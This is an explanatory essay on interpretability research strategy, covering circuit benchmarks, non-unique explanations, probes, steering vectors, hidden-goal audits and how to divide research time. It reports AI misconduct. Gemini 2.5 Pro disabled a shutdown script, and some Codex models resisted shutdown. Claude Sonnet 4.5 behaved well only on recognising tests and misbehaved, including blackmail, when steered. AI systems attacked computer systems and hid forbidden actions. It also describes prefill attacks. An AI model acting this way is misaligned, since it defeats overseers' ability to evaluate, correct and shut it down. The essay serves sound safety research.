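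The top method on the circuit leaderboard in September 2026 had an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) developed the top method in *Matryoshka attribution* by training one ranking of components to work at every circuit size. But a CPR of 5.6 means its circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does.

Arora and colleagues criticise CPR themselves, partly because high scores at some sizes can hide low ones at others. Large circuits also dominate the measure. Half of the area comes from circuits with 50–100% of the connections, and less than 1% from circuits with 0.1–1%, the ones small enough to study by hand.

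A month later, *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) reported a method that beat the leader's published circuits on CMD, necessity and specificity. Earlier in the year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* had reported that RelP beat the original methods on CMD in three of five Llama tasks. A team choosing a method should therefore look at the measure closest to its purpose, and CPR is a poor choice for explaining what the model does.

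All of these rankings concern where a computation happens. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on InterpBench to test whether AI agents can explain what the parts of a circuit do.

### Thousands of perfect explanations

A benchmark with a built-in circuit treats that circuit as the right answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one candidate would meet the usual criteria if researchers could check them all.

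Their main example is XOR, a function of two inputs that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Two different circuits can compute it:

- **Circuit 1:** P = a OR b, Q = a AND b, and the output is P AND NOT Q.
- **Circuit 2:** R = a AND NOT b, S = b AND NOT a, and the output is R OR S.

| a | b | P | Q | Output of circuit 1 | R | S | Output of circuit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
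| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuits give identical outputs, so testing more inputs can't distinguish them. Checking their internal values can, because when both inputs are 1, P and Q are on while R and S are off.

In a trained network, someone has to decide which activations count as "on". Suppose a neuron adds its two binary inputs, so its activations across the four rows of the truth table are 0, 1, 1 and 2. The neuron is an OR gate if the cut-off for "on" is 0.5 and an AND gate if it is 1.5.

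Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. They ran every possible part of the network by itself and found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. For each circuit, they then listed every way to label its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the neurons' activations, and found about 536 labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

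They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched each algorithm's internal steps, using the same kind of swap as the benchmark's carry test. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so a perfect score on the intervention test did not show which of the two the network used. Many of these matches differ only in which neurons they use, so the count exaggerates the number of different algorithms.

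The median number of explanations, counted as labelled circuits, rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number. Explanations were also not unique in a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

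None of these networks is a transformer, and researchers can't list every candidate in a language model. But the interchangeable copying circuits in Pythia suggest that language models have a similar problem.

### Why one direction of ablation misses backups

Backup parts are one source of these competing circuits. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, explain this with a small circuit made of three kinds of gate:

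B1 = A1 AND A2

B2 = A3 OR A4

C = B1 + B2

C is 2 when every part is on and 0 when every part is off. Researchers can switch off one part with the rest on, or switch on one part with the rest off.

| Part changed | C after switching it off | C after switching it on |
|---|---|---|
| A1 or A2 | 2 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| A3 or A4 | 2 → 2 | 0 → 1 |
| B1 or B2 | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

Most discovery methods only switch parts off, so fast estimates such as EAP miss both A3 and A4. ACDC removes parts as it goes, so it drops whichever of the two it tests first and keeps the other, which has become essential. The search order therefore determines whether the circuit contains A3 or A4, and both versions are equally small and perfectly faithful.

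Chen and colleagues run the search in both directions and compare the results. A connection that matters only when switched off belongs to an AND gate, one that matters only when switched on belongs to an OR gate, and one that matters both ways belongs to an adder. The comparison works only if the two searches return similar numbers of connections, or some adders will look like AND or OR gates.

In the name task on GPT-2 small, OR gates almost always joined parts with the same role, as expected of backups, while AND gates usually joined parts with different roles. Removing a two-direction circuit did more damage than removing a one-direction circuit with the same number of connections. The two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, so measuring only faithfulness would have shown no benefit.

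Backups can even make the main parts look like the less important ones. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched groups of heads in the name circuit, the name movers scored 0.14 and their backups 0.74. They then averaged over many tests that patched different sets of heads together and held some later components at their original values, so that those components could not compensate. In this average, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

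### Measuring depth with proofs

Measuring depth by the share of parts with a known role depends on someone's judgement about what counts as known. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) replaces that judgement with the kind of accuracy proof that Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used on networks that combine rearrangements. The paper scores an explanation by the length of the proof it makes possible and the accuracy that the proof guarantees. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof or a higher guaranteed accuracy.

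Researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has a single attention head, which attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

Without an explanation of how the model works, a proof has to check the model on all 64⁴ inputs (about 16.8 million). A shorter proof splits the model into separate paths and shows that checking sequences with at most three different numbers is enough. The shortest proofs also use the fact that the head attends more to larger numbers. They avoid checking every combination by assuming that whatever the explanation leaves out has the worst possible effect.

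| Proof | Approximate operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Split the model into paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the preference for larger numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating averages from variation | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows show that using an explanation better can raise the guaranteed accuracy without lengthening the proof. Some parts of the model hardly vary with one of the numbers, and handling their average separately from the small variation around it roughly doubles the guaranteed accuracy. Guarantees also tended to be higher for models whose attention depended more purely on a number's size, which suggests that the measure tracks how well the explanation fits.

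The models are 99.92% accurate, far above the guaranteed 70.2%. Small unexplained effects mostly cancel out in practice, but without an explanation of why they cancel, a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they add up. A low guarantee may therefore mean that the explanation is poor or that nobody has found a good way to turn it into a proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs for grading explanations on both accuracy and simplicity, but Gross and colleagues tested them only on one-layer models without MLP blocks. They also say the proofs gave them no fundamentally new insights.

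### Whether more time can settle the question

Spending more time on one case helps only if the team runs a test for which the competing explanations predict different results. Méloux and colleagues had already checked every circuit in the XOR network, and thousands of explanations met the criteria. Preferring simpler explanations did not narrow these to one. In the gate example, switching parts off one at a time would never reveal both A3 and A4, while switching them on reveals both immediately.

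A team with two plausible explanations should look for an intervention that would give different results under each. If it finds none, the difference may not matter. Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that having several explanations is harmless if they all predict the model's behaviour and help people control it. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

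The reply is convincing only for uses where the explanations agree. The Clock and the Pizza both give the right sums, but they differ in which pairs of numbers produce a weak signal. In the gate example, a team that only wants to predict C on ordinary inputs can use either the circuit with A3 or the one with A4, but a team that removes A3 to disable B2 will fail because A4 still turns B2 on.

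## Tests on practical tasks and what research teams concluded

When several explanations fit all the evidence, a team may need only one that works for its purpose. Some teams therefore judge interpretability methods by whether they help with practical tasks, such as catching a model in a lie or finding out why it misbehaved. The final aim usually concerns future models, which nobody can test yet, so the team needs a proxy task, a stand-in for that aim that it can measure today. For example, a team that wants to evaluate how future models really behave might try to stop a current model from behaving differently when it recognises a test.

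*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, describes how such tasks changed the team's view of sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 working on autoencoders. At first it measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reproduce a model's activations with a given number of active features. New designs improved this score, but nobody knew what score a useful tool would need. The team learned far more once it tried the features on practical tasks.

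### Detecting a known concept

Suppose a team wants to detect harmful requests. It can collect requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless, record the activations each one produces, and train a linear probe, which gives every activation a weight:

score = (w₁ × a₁) + (w₂ × a₂) + … + (wₙ × aₙ) + b

Here the a's are the activations, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and a score above zero means "harmful". Such a probe can rely on accidental patterns in its training data. If the harmful examples happen to be longer than the harmless ones, the probe may partly learn to detect length and then miss short harmful requests.

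A probe can also take a handful of autoencoder features as input instead of the raw activations. Google DeepMind's team predicted that these probes would work better on text unlike their training data, but they mostly did not. Autoencoders did similarly badly at unlearning, where researchers try to remove specific knowledge from a model. The team mentions one partial exception, a study in which autoencoder features seemed better for detecting personal information, though they did worse on purely English text.

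The ordinary probe probably performs better because researchers train it on the concept they want to detect, while an autoencoder learns its features without information about which concept they will later need. The autoencoder also loses some of the information in the activations and may split one concept among many features.

Probes also require very little extra computation, because they reuse activations the model already computes. In a companion post, Google DeepMind suggests using them as the first layer of a monitoring system, with more resource-intensive checks for whatever they flag. The post also cites researchers who got the best available hallucination probes by building a dataset for the purpose, so a team may gain more from better examples than from a more elaborate method.

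### Changing a known concept

Anthropic's usual alignment tests turned up no harmful or deceptive behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. A team led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic dealt with this by steering the model, which means adding a fixed vector to its activations, or subtracting one, while it runs.

1. Run the model on a pair of prompts, one suggesting that it is in a test and one suggesting that it is talking to a real user.
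2. Subtract the second set of activations from the first. The difference is the steering vector.
3. Subtract this vector from the model's activations during the alignment tests.

If activations had only two numbers, the test prompt might give (5, 2) and the user prompt (1, 3). The vector would be the difference, (4, −1), and subtracting it from a later activation of (6, 4) would give (2, 5).

With the vector subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. The vector came from a single pair of prompts, yet sparse autoencoders did no better. Google DeepMind's team had worked on autoencoders the year before and would have expected them to make this kind of steering easier. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the team's change of direction, Nanda said that on such tasks autoencoders "lost to dumb things like steering vectors and linear probes".

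The method's simplicity weakens the 8% figure. The vector contains everything that differs between the two prompts, not just the idea of a test. If part of that difference encourages bad behaviour, steering could have caused some of the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind's team doesn't believe this happened, but lists it as something to check. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail, so a model that no longer mentions tests may still recognise them. Researchers got a useful result without knowing how the model recognises tests, but they would need to understand that better to say exactly what the 8% measures.

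### Finding a cause nobody suspected

Both tasks begin with a concept the researchers can name. Autoencoders do better when researchers don't know what to look for, because the list of active features may include something nobody would have thought to test.

Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, supervised by Google DeepMind's team, used autoencoders to study why models make up facts. They came across features that seemed to be active when the model knew facts about a person or thing, and others when it did not. Steering with these features could make a model invent an answer instead of saying "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to an easy question.

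Many vectors could disrupt a model's willingness to answer, so that effect alone would be weak evidence. But the search that produced these features did not use data on whether the model answered or declined, so they passed this test without having been selected for it. A probe could have detected the same distinction, but only after someone had thought of it and collected examples.

### Looking for a hidden goal

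Auditing exercises test this kind of discovery under controlled conditions. Researchers train a model to pursue a secret goal, and teams that don't know the goal try to find it. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a digest of new papers, describes an exercise in which one team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and failed to find the goal.

The researchers then compared eight auditing techniques, this time knowing the answer. Analysing the training data and examining autoencoder features worked best. Keyword searches were less useful because the auditor had to guess what to search for. One promising technique, which needed no access to the model's internals, was to have the model play a character other than the usual assistant, since another character may have the same knowledge but be less inclined to hide it.

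The exercise was easier than a real audit in two ways. The hidden goal came from documents written for the purpose, so it had a single source that auditors could find, while a goal that emerged in ordinary training might have many diffuse causes. The auditors also received a dataset that included some of those documents. Google DeepMind's team points out that some of the successful solutions were therefore sophisticated searches for suspicious text, and doubts that this would work on a real case. One team with restricted access failed, but a single result can't separate the effect of access from the team's skill or luck.

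Simple methods can compete here too. In a prefill attack, a researcher forces the model's answer to begin with words such as "My secret plan is" and lets the model finish the sentence. Google DeepMind's team reports that these attacks were the best available way to extract secret knowledge from models.

### Turning activations into text

A person or another model still has to interpret a list of autoencoder features. Some newer tools produce written descriptions directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model to work together.

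1. The first copy receives an activation from the model under study and describes it in words.
2. The second copy receives only that description and tries to reconstruct the activation.
3. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

If the activation encodes that the user is probably a nurse, mentioning this should help the second copy reconstruct the activation. But the training doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. In practice, the descriptions read like plausible explanations. In tests on three Claude models, they became more informative as training continued, and they could include a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from context.

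Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In some cases, the descriptions indicated that the model believed it was in a test, although it had not said so. The researchers supported these findings with other methods. This matters because a fluent sentence can be just as wrong as a list of features but is easier to believe. They also used a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with access to the descriptions did better than agents without them, and could succeed even without the model's training data. This partly answers the objection that auditors had succeeded by searching the data.

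Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads concepts out of a model's middle layers. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens uses one table per layer, averaged over many positions in many texts. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some positions add enough noise to spoil the average. An improved version sorts activations into clusters, calculates a table for each cluster, and learns a weight for each table, which mostly means discarding the bad ones. This version found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, though Anthropic describes the result as preliminary.

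These tools let researchers examine many activations briefly with little effort. A description of one activation can suggest that the model represents the prompt as a possible test, but it doesn't explain how that representation arose or whether it affected the answer. Answering those questions still requires interventions.

### When the written reasoning is enough

Google DeepMind's team investigated one worrying behaviour without looking inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems in a computer terminal when a message warned that it would shut down before finishing them all. The model had access to the shutdown script and sometimes disabled it, even after being told to allow the shutdown.

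When a model couldn't both finish its problems and allow itself to be shut down, it sometimes put the problems first. This could have been an attempt at self-preservation, but the model's written reasoning, which the researchers read first, suggested that it was confused about which took priority. The researchers tested this by stating in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, and the model then complied every time. They stopped there because their prediction had already come true and a more elaborate method would have taken more work.

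The explanation did not hold for every model. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

### Google DeepMind's case for proxy tasks

These experiences led Google DeepMind's team to give up near-complete reverse engineering as its main goal. Its priority is to prepare for AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and it wants its research to be useful within about ten years. The team gives three main reasons why full understanding seems far away.

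- **Autoencoders remain inaccurate.** Larger ones find new concepts in what smaller ones had left out, and the remaining error shows no sign of disappearing.
- **Models compensate for damage.** Backup parts make the results of ablation hard to interpret.
- **Behaviour has become more complicated.** Current models write long chains of reasoning, use tools, and choose words partly at random, while most circuit methods study how a model computes a single word.

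These reasons rest on the team's view that a network has some clear structure, which accounts for the main influences on its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also matter for performance. Researchers have succeeded with the clear structure but made little progress on the messy rules. If this is right, the first weeks of a close study will usually teach a team much more than the last ones.

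The name circuit in GPT-2 small fits that description, since it reproduces nearly all of the model's right answers but few of its errors. But those errors are also a reason to care about the long tail, which a team can't always ignore if it wants to know when a model will fail.

#### Choosing and checking a task

The team recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the model's reasoning, probing and steering, and developing new methods only when these fail. It also suggests judging a proxy task by whether researchers who succeeded at it would really believe they had made progress towards their final aim. For example, a lie detector might score perfectly by recognising statements such as "I should lie now" in a model's reasoning, but it would miss a model that lied without writing such statements.

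Researchers can start a project by following their curiosity instead of choosing a practical task, as long as they set a time limit in advance (the team aims for two weeks) and then look for a task that tests what they found. This can be a prediction, preferably about the model's behaviour. "Steering with this vector makes the model more likely to blackmail someone" is better evidence than "this feature matters and seems to represent tests".

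Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from to find out what a language model learns when developers train it to reason. For each word, they measured how much the two models' predictions differed. Large differences were rare and often came at the start of sentences beginning with "Wait", where the model goes back to reconsider. Given the word "Wait", the base model could continue quite well, which suggested that it could already reconsider but had not learned when to do so.

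To test their explanation, the researchers built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only decided when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The researchers had not planned this task at the start, but the hybrid would probably have failed if their explanation had been badly wrong.

In a second project, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang started with a fixed task, which was to control what a model learns from data in which every example contains a misleading cue. After several ideas failed, they found that they could remove the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training. This could prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more widely. The method doesn't require changes to the data or a full account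 of how the model uses the concepts.

#### What the approach may miss

Google DeepMind's team holds studies of toy models and GPT-2 small to a higher standard, because those models may have quirks that leading models lack. Many of the field's most detailed explanations come from such models. Yet the team argues against full reverse engineering partly because models compensate for damage, and the study of names in GPT-2 small provided an early and detailed example of this. Researchers can therefore learn about their methods from a close study even if the circuit it describes never appears in a newer model.

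Critics also argue that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that nobody can predict their uses. Newton and Darwin could hardly have named a practical benefit in advance, let alone one within ten years. The team accepts that this may be true and that some researchers should follow their curiosity. It thinks too many already do, because they enjoy it, but admits that it can't easily tell how researchers divide their time. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work to do.

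Lindsey's team at Anthropic holds a view somewhere between these positions. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful along the way. The steering work began when the researchers wondered what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use. Another project, led by Christina Lu, began with the question of what the "assistant" character in a chatbot is. The researchers explored for a month or two without a clear goal, then found a direction in activation space that seemed to represent the assistant. They needed this direction before they could ask whether strengthening it made the model harder to manipulate.

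A strict two-week limit might have ended that project. Google DeepMind's team suggests that Lindsey's group can reasonably explore for longer because it has good judgement and early access to new models, which have more left to discover. That is plausible, but a list of successful projects can't show how many similar explorations found nothing.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI, first author of the work on weight-sparse transformers, defended the ambitious goal in the same month, as a personal opinion. Gao compares practical methods to finding a fault in a program by adding lines that print its values, where each attempt reveals a little and the overall picture may be misleading. Gao likens understanding the mechanism to using a debugger, which lets a programmer inspect the program directly and notice false assumptions.

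This matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour. A model with good aims and a model hiding bad ones may give identical answers in every test developers can devise. The shutdown case was easier because a clearer instruction could distinguish confusion from disobedience.

Gao's second argument is that future models will probably differ a great deal from current ones. Developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working. They lack this advantage with a steering vector that works for reasons they don't understand. The strength of this argument depends on how much knowledge carries over from one model to the next. Across existing models, kinds of heads and sequences of steps often recur, but exact circuits usually don't.

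Gao also disputes the idea that only practical tasks give useful feedback. Researchers can adopt increasingly strict tests of an explanation, and every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests that Gao knows of, which leaves a lot of room for measurable progress. Weight-sparse models show that such progress is possible, at least in small models trained for the purpose. Gao thinks the main obstacle is social, because a paper that meets a stricter standard may look no more impressive than an earlier paper that met a looser one. Gao's next target is a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

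A reader objected in the comments that full understanding is impossible if it means one person can answer any question about a model. Models absorb much of the detail of the world, and no one can hold all of it in their head. Giving the person plenty of time for each question doesn't fully solve the problem, because to be certain of an answer, they would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model could overturn it, which again requires knowing about the whole model.

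The commenter also considered a weaker goal of strong arguments instead of certainty. Even this is difficult because models contain backup parts and heads that work against the right answer, and the commenter doubted that such a goal would still differ from the pragmatic one. But the commenter supports most of the research that Gao describes and accepts that much of it may apply better to very different future systems. The two sides therefore disagree more about what the projects can achieve than about which ones deserve support.

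The objection about hidden structure is strongest against claims that something is absent. Researchers can explain why a model deceived one user if they have good evidence about that event, but showing that it never deceives anyone would require ruling out every mechanism that could produce deception. For this reason, Google DeepMind chooses the first kind of problem in its companion post. The post describes interpretability as good at qualitative insight, such as identifying the main reason for a behaviour, and poor at complete or precise accounts.

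### Anthropic's shift in 2026

Anthropic had long had the ambitious goal of breaking models into understandable components and describing how they work together. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team now focuses on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still does basic research on how models think and generalise, but at several levels of detail.

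One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This complicates the advice to start with the simplest method. Reading the reasoning was enough to explain why Gemini resisted shutdown, but it may not be enough for a model that does more of its thinking internally.

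The other main reason is a series of incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Developers need to find the causes and explain them to the public. Doing so often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" at the time, which its outputs may not reveal.

Lindsey also reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is going well. Anthropic already relies on tools that do this for some of its monitoring, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The change is strong evidence that an experienced team with full access to its company's models no longer expects complete accounts soon enough to meet its immediate needs. It is weaker evidence that such accounts are impossible, because much of the argument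 is about urgency.

### Neurons at the speed of AI agents

Cammarata draws nearly the opposite lesson from the past few years. If most neurons are understandable as they are, researchers don't need to untangle them first and can go back to what Cammarata calls "rapid normal science". They can look at neurons and circuits directly, watch data flow through them, and have AI agents run many experiments to test each explanation.

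A person who spends a month on each neuron can study only a few, while thousands of agents could each run dozens of experiments on a different one. This would change the choice between depth and breadth. Cammarata argues for treating each neuron and circuit according to its own role and history, and agents could do this kind of qualitative research at a scale where only brief checks were possible before.

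Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. Its preliminary audits of neurons in Qwen3-32B support the first step. Similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, are left for a companion paper. But agents would also have to find out how neurons work together to produce a behaviour. testingthewaters adds that outsiders can't tell whether the techniques work on leading companies' models, whose designs are secret, though much of the work probably transfers.

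No one has yet published a comparison of agents studying neurons and people using simple methods on the same practical task. Researchers would learn more about the value of the approach from such a comparison than from another estimate of how many neurons are clean.

### Practical work can be deep

Whether a team's goal is ambitious or practical doesn't determine how deep its research is, because the team chooses separately how to divide its time.

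| Goal | Much time on one case | Little time on each of many cases |
|---|---|---|
| Full understanding | The name circuit in GPT-2 small | Cammarata's audits of neurons |
| A practical result | Finding out why one model attacked a computer system | A probe that checks every conversation |

An investigation of a single incident can be as deep as any study of a circuit. The researchers may have to consider several motives, devise a test for each, and rule out confusion, a misleading prompt or a fault in the test environment. They need more than a plausible first impression if their conclusion could lead a company to withdraw a model. Unlike researchers conducting an ambitious study, they can stop once they know what caused the event, even if most of the model remains unexplained.

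Practical work can also be broad. Google DeepMind's team used language models to search the transcripts of Gemini 3 Pro's training for strange behaviour. They found signs that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested. They also found expressions of frustration, such as "My trust in reality is fading". The search didn't explain why the model wrote such things, but it gave the researchers cases to study further.

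Google DeepMind's team lists "deep dives" among the particular strengths of interpretability researchers, and Anthropic's new priorities call for more investigations of single incidents. The number of people who favour practical goals is therefore not an argument for breadth.

### Who is giving the advice

These strategy statements are researchers' accounts of their own experience, not experiments. The researchers' judgement deserves weight because they have tried many methods and seen failures that were never published. But none of the statements reports how many projects the team started, how many succeeded, or what the same people would have achieved with another approach.

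They also have their own interests. Gao is defending a research programme that includes Gao's own method. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic work for companies that need to evaluate and monitor new models, although Google DeepMind's team denies changing direction to prove itself useful to Google. Cammarata works at Goodfire. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

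Statements are more persuasive when they go against a researcher's own past work. Google DeepMind's team had done extensive work on autoencoders before giving them lower priority, and Anthropic had built much of its reputation on the research that it now treats as less urgent. Cammarata's rejection of the car-and-dog circuit is persuasive for the same reason, because Cammarata helped to discover it. The optimistic forecast about AI agents is less persuasive by this standard, since it would make Cammarata's current work more valuable.

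The agreement between Google DeepMind and Anthropic is somewhat weaker evidence than two independent judgements would be, because the researchers discuss their plans with one another and both teams rely on the steering of Sonnet 4.5 as an example. Lindsey also commented on drafts of both the Google DeepMind statement and Gao's reply. The measured results are better evidence. They support the narrower conclusion that a team should try a probe or a steering vector before it trains an autoencoder if it can already name the concept it wants to detect or change.

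## How to divide limited research time

Even the simplest methods take time to try, so a team has to decide how many phenomena to study and how long to spend on each. Statisticians and decision theorists have built models of similar choices. The best mix of depth and breadth differs across these models because some are for estimating an average, some for picking the best option, and others for learning how a cause produces its effect.

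### Estimating an average

Suppose a team wants to know what share of a model's errors an automatically discovered circuit reproduces, averaged over many behaviours. For each behaviour, the team has to write prompts, collect errors and run the search. It can then check the circuit on one or more new kinds of prompt. Statisticians call this two-stage sampling. If the team picks n phenomena at random and runs m checks on each,

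variance of the average = B/n + W/(n × m)

Here B is the variation between phenomena and W is the variation between checks of the same phenomenon. The variance measures how much the average would change if the team repeated the study with a new random sample. Extra checks reduce only the second term, so more work on one phenomenon cannot remove the uncertainty about the others.

If each phenomenon takes c₁ days to set up and each check takes c₂ days, the variance for a fixed budget is lowest when

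m = √((c₁ ÷ c₂) × (W ÷ B))

With c₁ = 10, c₂ = 1 and W ÷ B = 0.4, m is √(10 × 0.4), or 2. Each phenomenon then takes 12 days, so 120 days are enough for ten. The table compares this with other ways to divide the same 120 days, with B set to 1.

| Checks per phenomenon | Phenomena | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.34 |
| 110 | 1 | 1.00 |

The team loses little by running five checks instead of two, but a great deal by spending all its time on one phenomenon.

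If AI agents cut the set-up time from ten days to one, the formula gives m = 0.63. Every phenomenon needs at least one check, so m is 1 and the team can study 60 phenomena. The variance falls to 0.023, about a fifth of what it was. If agents instead cut only the time per check, to a tenth of a day, the best m would rise to about 6 and the number of phenomena would hardly change. Agents can therefore favour breadth or depth, depending on whether they speed up set-up or checking.

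The formula leaves out any error that all the measurements share. Suppose true scores have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points across behaviours, and the agents overestimate every score by 3.1 points. If researchers working by hand would not have made this error, it cancels the whole benefit of studying 60 phenomena instead of ten.

### When partial understanding is worth little

Two-stage sampling helps answer questions such as "How common is this?" but not "How does it work?", because an average over 60 circuits doesn't explain any of them. To divide time between explanations, a team needs to consider how the value of an explanation grows with more work.

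If value grows with the square root of the days spent, one phenomenon studied for 120 days is worth √120, or about 11, while ten phenomena studied for 12 days each are worth 10 × √12, or about 35. If value grows with the square of the days, the long study is worth 14,400 and the ten short ones are worth 1,440 in total. In the extreme case, an explanation has no value until it is nearly complete, so if that takes 100 days, the ten short studies are worth nothing.

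Studying one part of a model in more depth often has diminishing returns. The researchers who studied curve detectors for months had understood the basics at first glance. But a team that wants to show that a model has no hidden mechanism for deception gains little until it has explained almost all of the model, since the mechanism could be in whatever part remains unexplained.

A team with limited time can reach near-complete understanding with less work by choosing a narrower phenomenon. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao suggests explaining a small slice of an existing model by connecting a weight-sparse model to it on one specific kind of text.

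### Finding the best candidate

A team that plans one long study has to choose a phenomenon likely to be worth the effort. *Heuristics and optimal solutions to the breadth–depth dilemma* (Moreno-Bote, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2020) models this kind of choice. In the model, a person has many options, each with an unknown probability of success, and a fixed number of trials for testing them. The person must assign all the trials before seeing any results, and then chooses the option that looks best.

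If every probability of success is equally likely in advance, testing M options L times each leads to a choice with an expected success rate of

1 − (1ᴹ + 2ᴹ + … + (L + 1)ᴹ) ÷ ((L + 1)ᴹ × (L + 2))

With four trials, testing four options once gives 1 − (1 + 16) ÷ (16 × 3), or 0.65. Testing two options twice gives 0.61, so breadth is better. With 100 trials, both extremes do badly:

| Options tested | Trials each | Expected success rate of the choice |
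|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.66 |

Suppose a person has 100 trials to divide among options. If they try 100 options once each, about half will succeed, and nothing will distinguish the successful ones from each other. If they instead try two options 50 times each, they will know both very well, but neither may be good.

Moreno-Bote and colleagues found that pure breadth is best up to about five trials. Beyond that, the best number of options to test is roughly the square root of the number of trials, so a person with 100 times as many trials should test only about ten times as many options. The best number also depends on how common good options are. With 20 trials, it is about ten if good options are rare and about five if they are common. *Fluctuations in Sequential Many-Alternative Decisions Reveal Strategies Beyond Immediate Reward Maximisation* reports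 that people come close to this policy in experiments.

*Optimal allocation of finite sampling capacity in accumulator models* (2021) presents a later model that replaces separate trials with continuous time, which a person can divide freely among options. When time is short, the best policy in this model is to sample exactly five options, regardless of how common good options are.

Researchers can leave some of their time unallocated until they see early results. When Moreno-Bote and colleagues let results arrive in waves, the best strategy usually began with many options and spent later trials on those that had done best so far. But using the square-root rule with everything fixed in advance was never more than 9% worse, so finding the perfect schedule matters less than avoiding the extremes of depth and breadth.

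Unlike these options, interpretability projects take time to set up, which favours testing fewer of them. A short trial also rarely ends in clear success or failure, and an easy phenomenon may look better after two weeks than an important one. The model supports starting broadly and then narrowing, but its numbers don't apply directly to research.

### Learning how a cause works

*Going Wide, Going Deep*, by the political scientists Humphreys and Jacobs (2023), compares collecting a little information about many cases with studying fewer cases in detail. In one example, a supposed cause and its effect always occur together in 2,000 cases, but a third factor might produce both. The estimated average effect is 0.86, with a standard deviation of 0.152, on a scale where 1 means the cause always makes the difference.

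Adding another 2,000 cases with the same pattern barely changes the estimate or the standard deviation, which become 0.88 and 0.149. Measuring the third factor in 20 of the original cases can change them a great deal. If the third factor is unrelated to the other two, the estimate rises to 0.98 and the standard deviation falls to 0.004. If it always occurs with them, the estimate falls to 0.79 and the standard deviation rises slightly to 0.166, because the two explanations can't be distinguished from the data.

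A survey of neurons may not show which ones cause a behavior. A neuron that activates whenever a model refuses a request might cause the refusals, or it might only respond to the harmful words that cause them. Recording it on thousands more prompts doesn't show which. Ablating it on 20 prompts can show that it contributes to the refusals, although other components could compensate and hide its effect.

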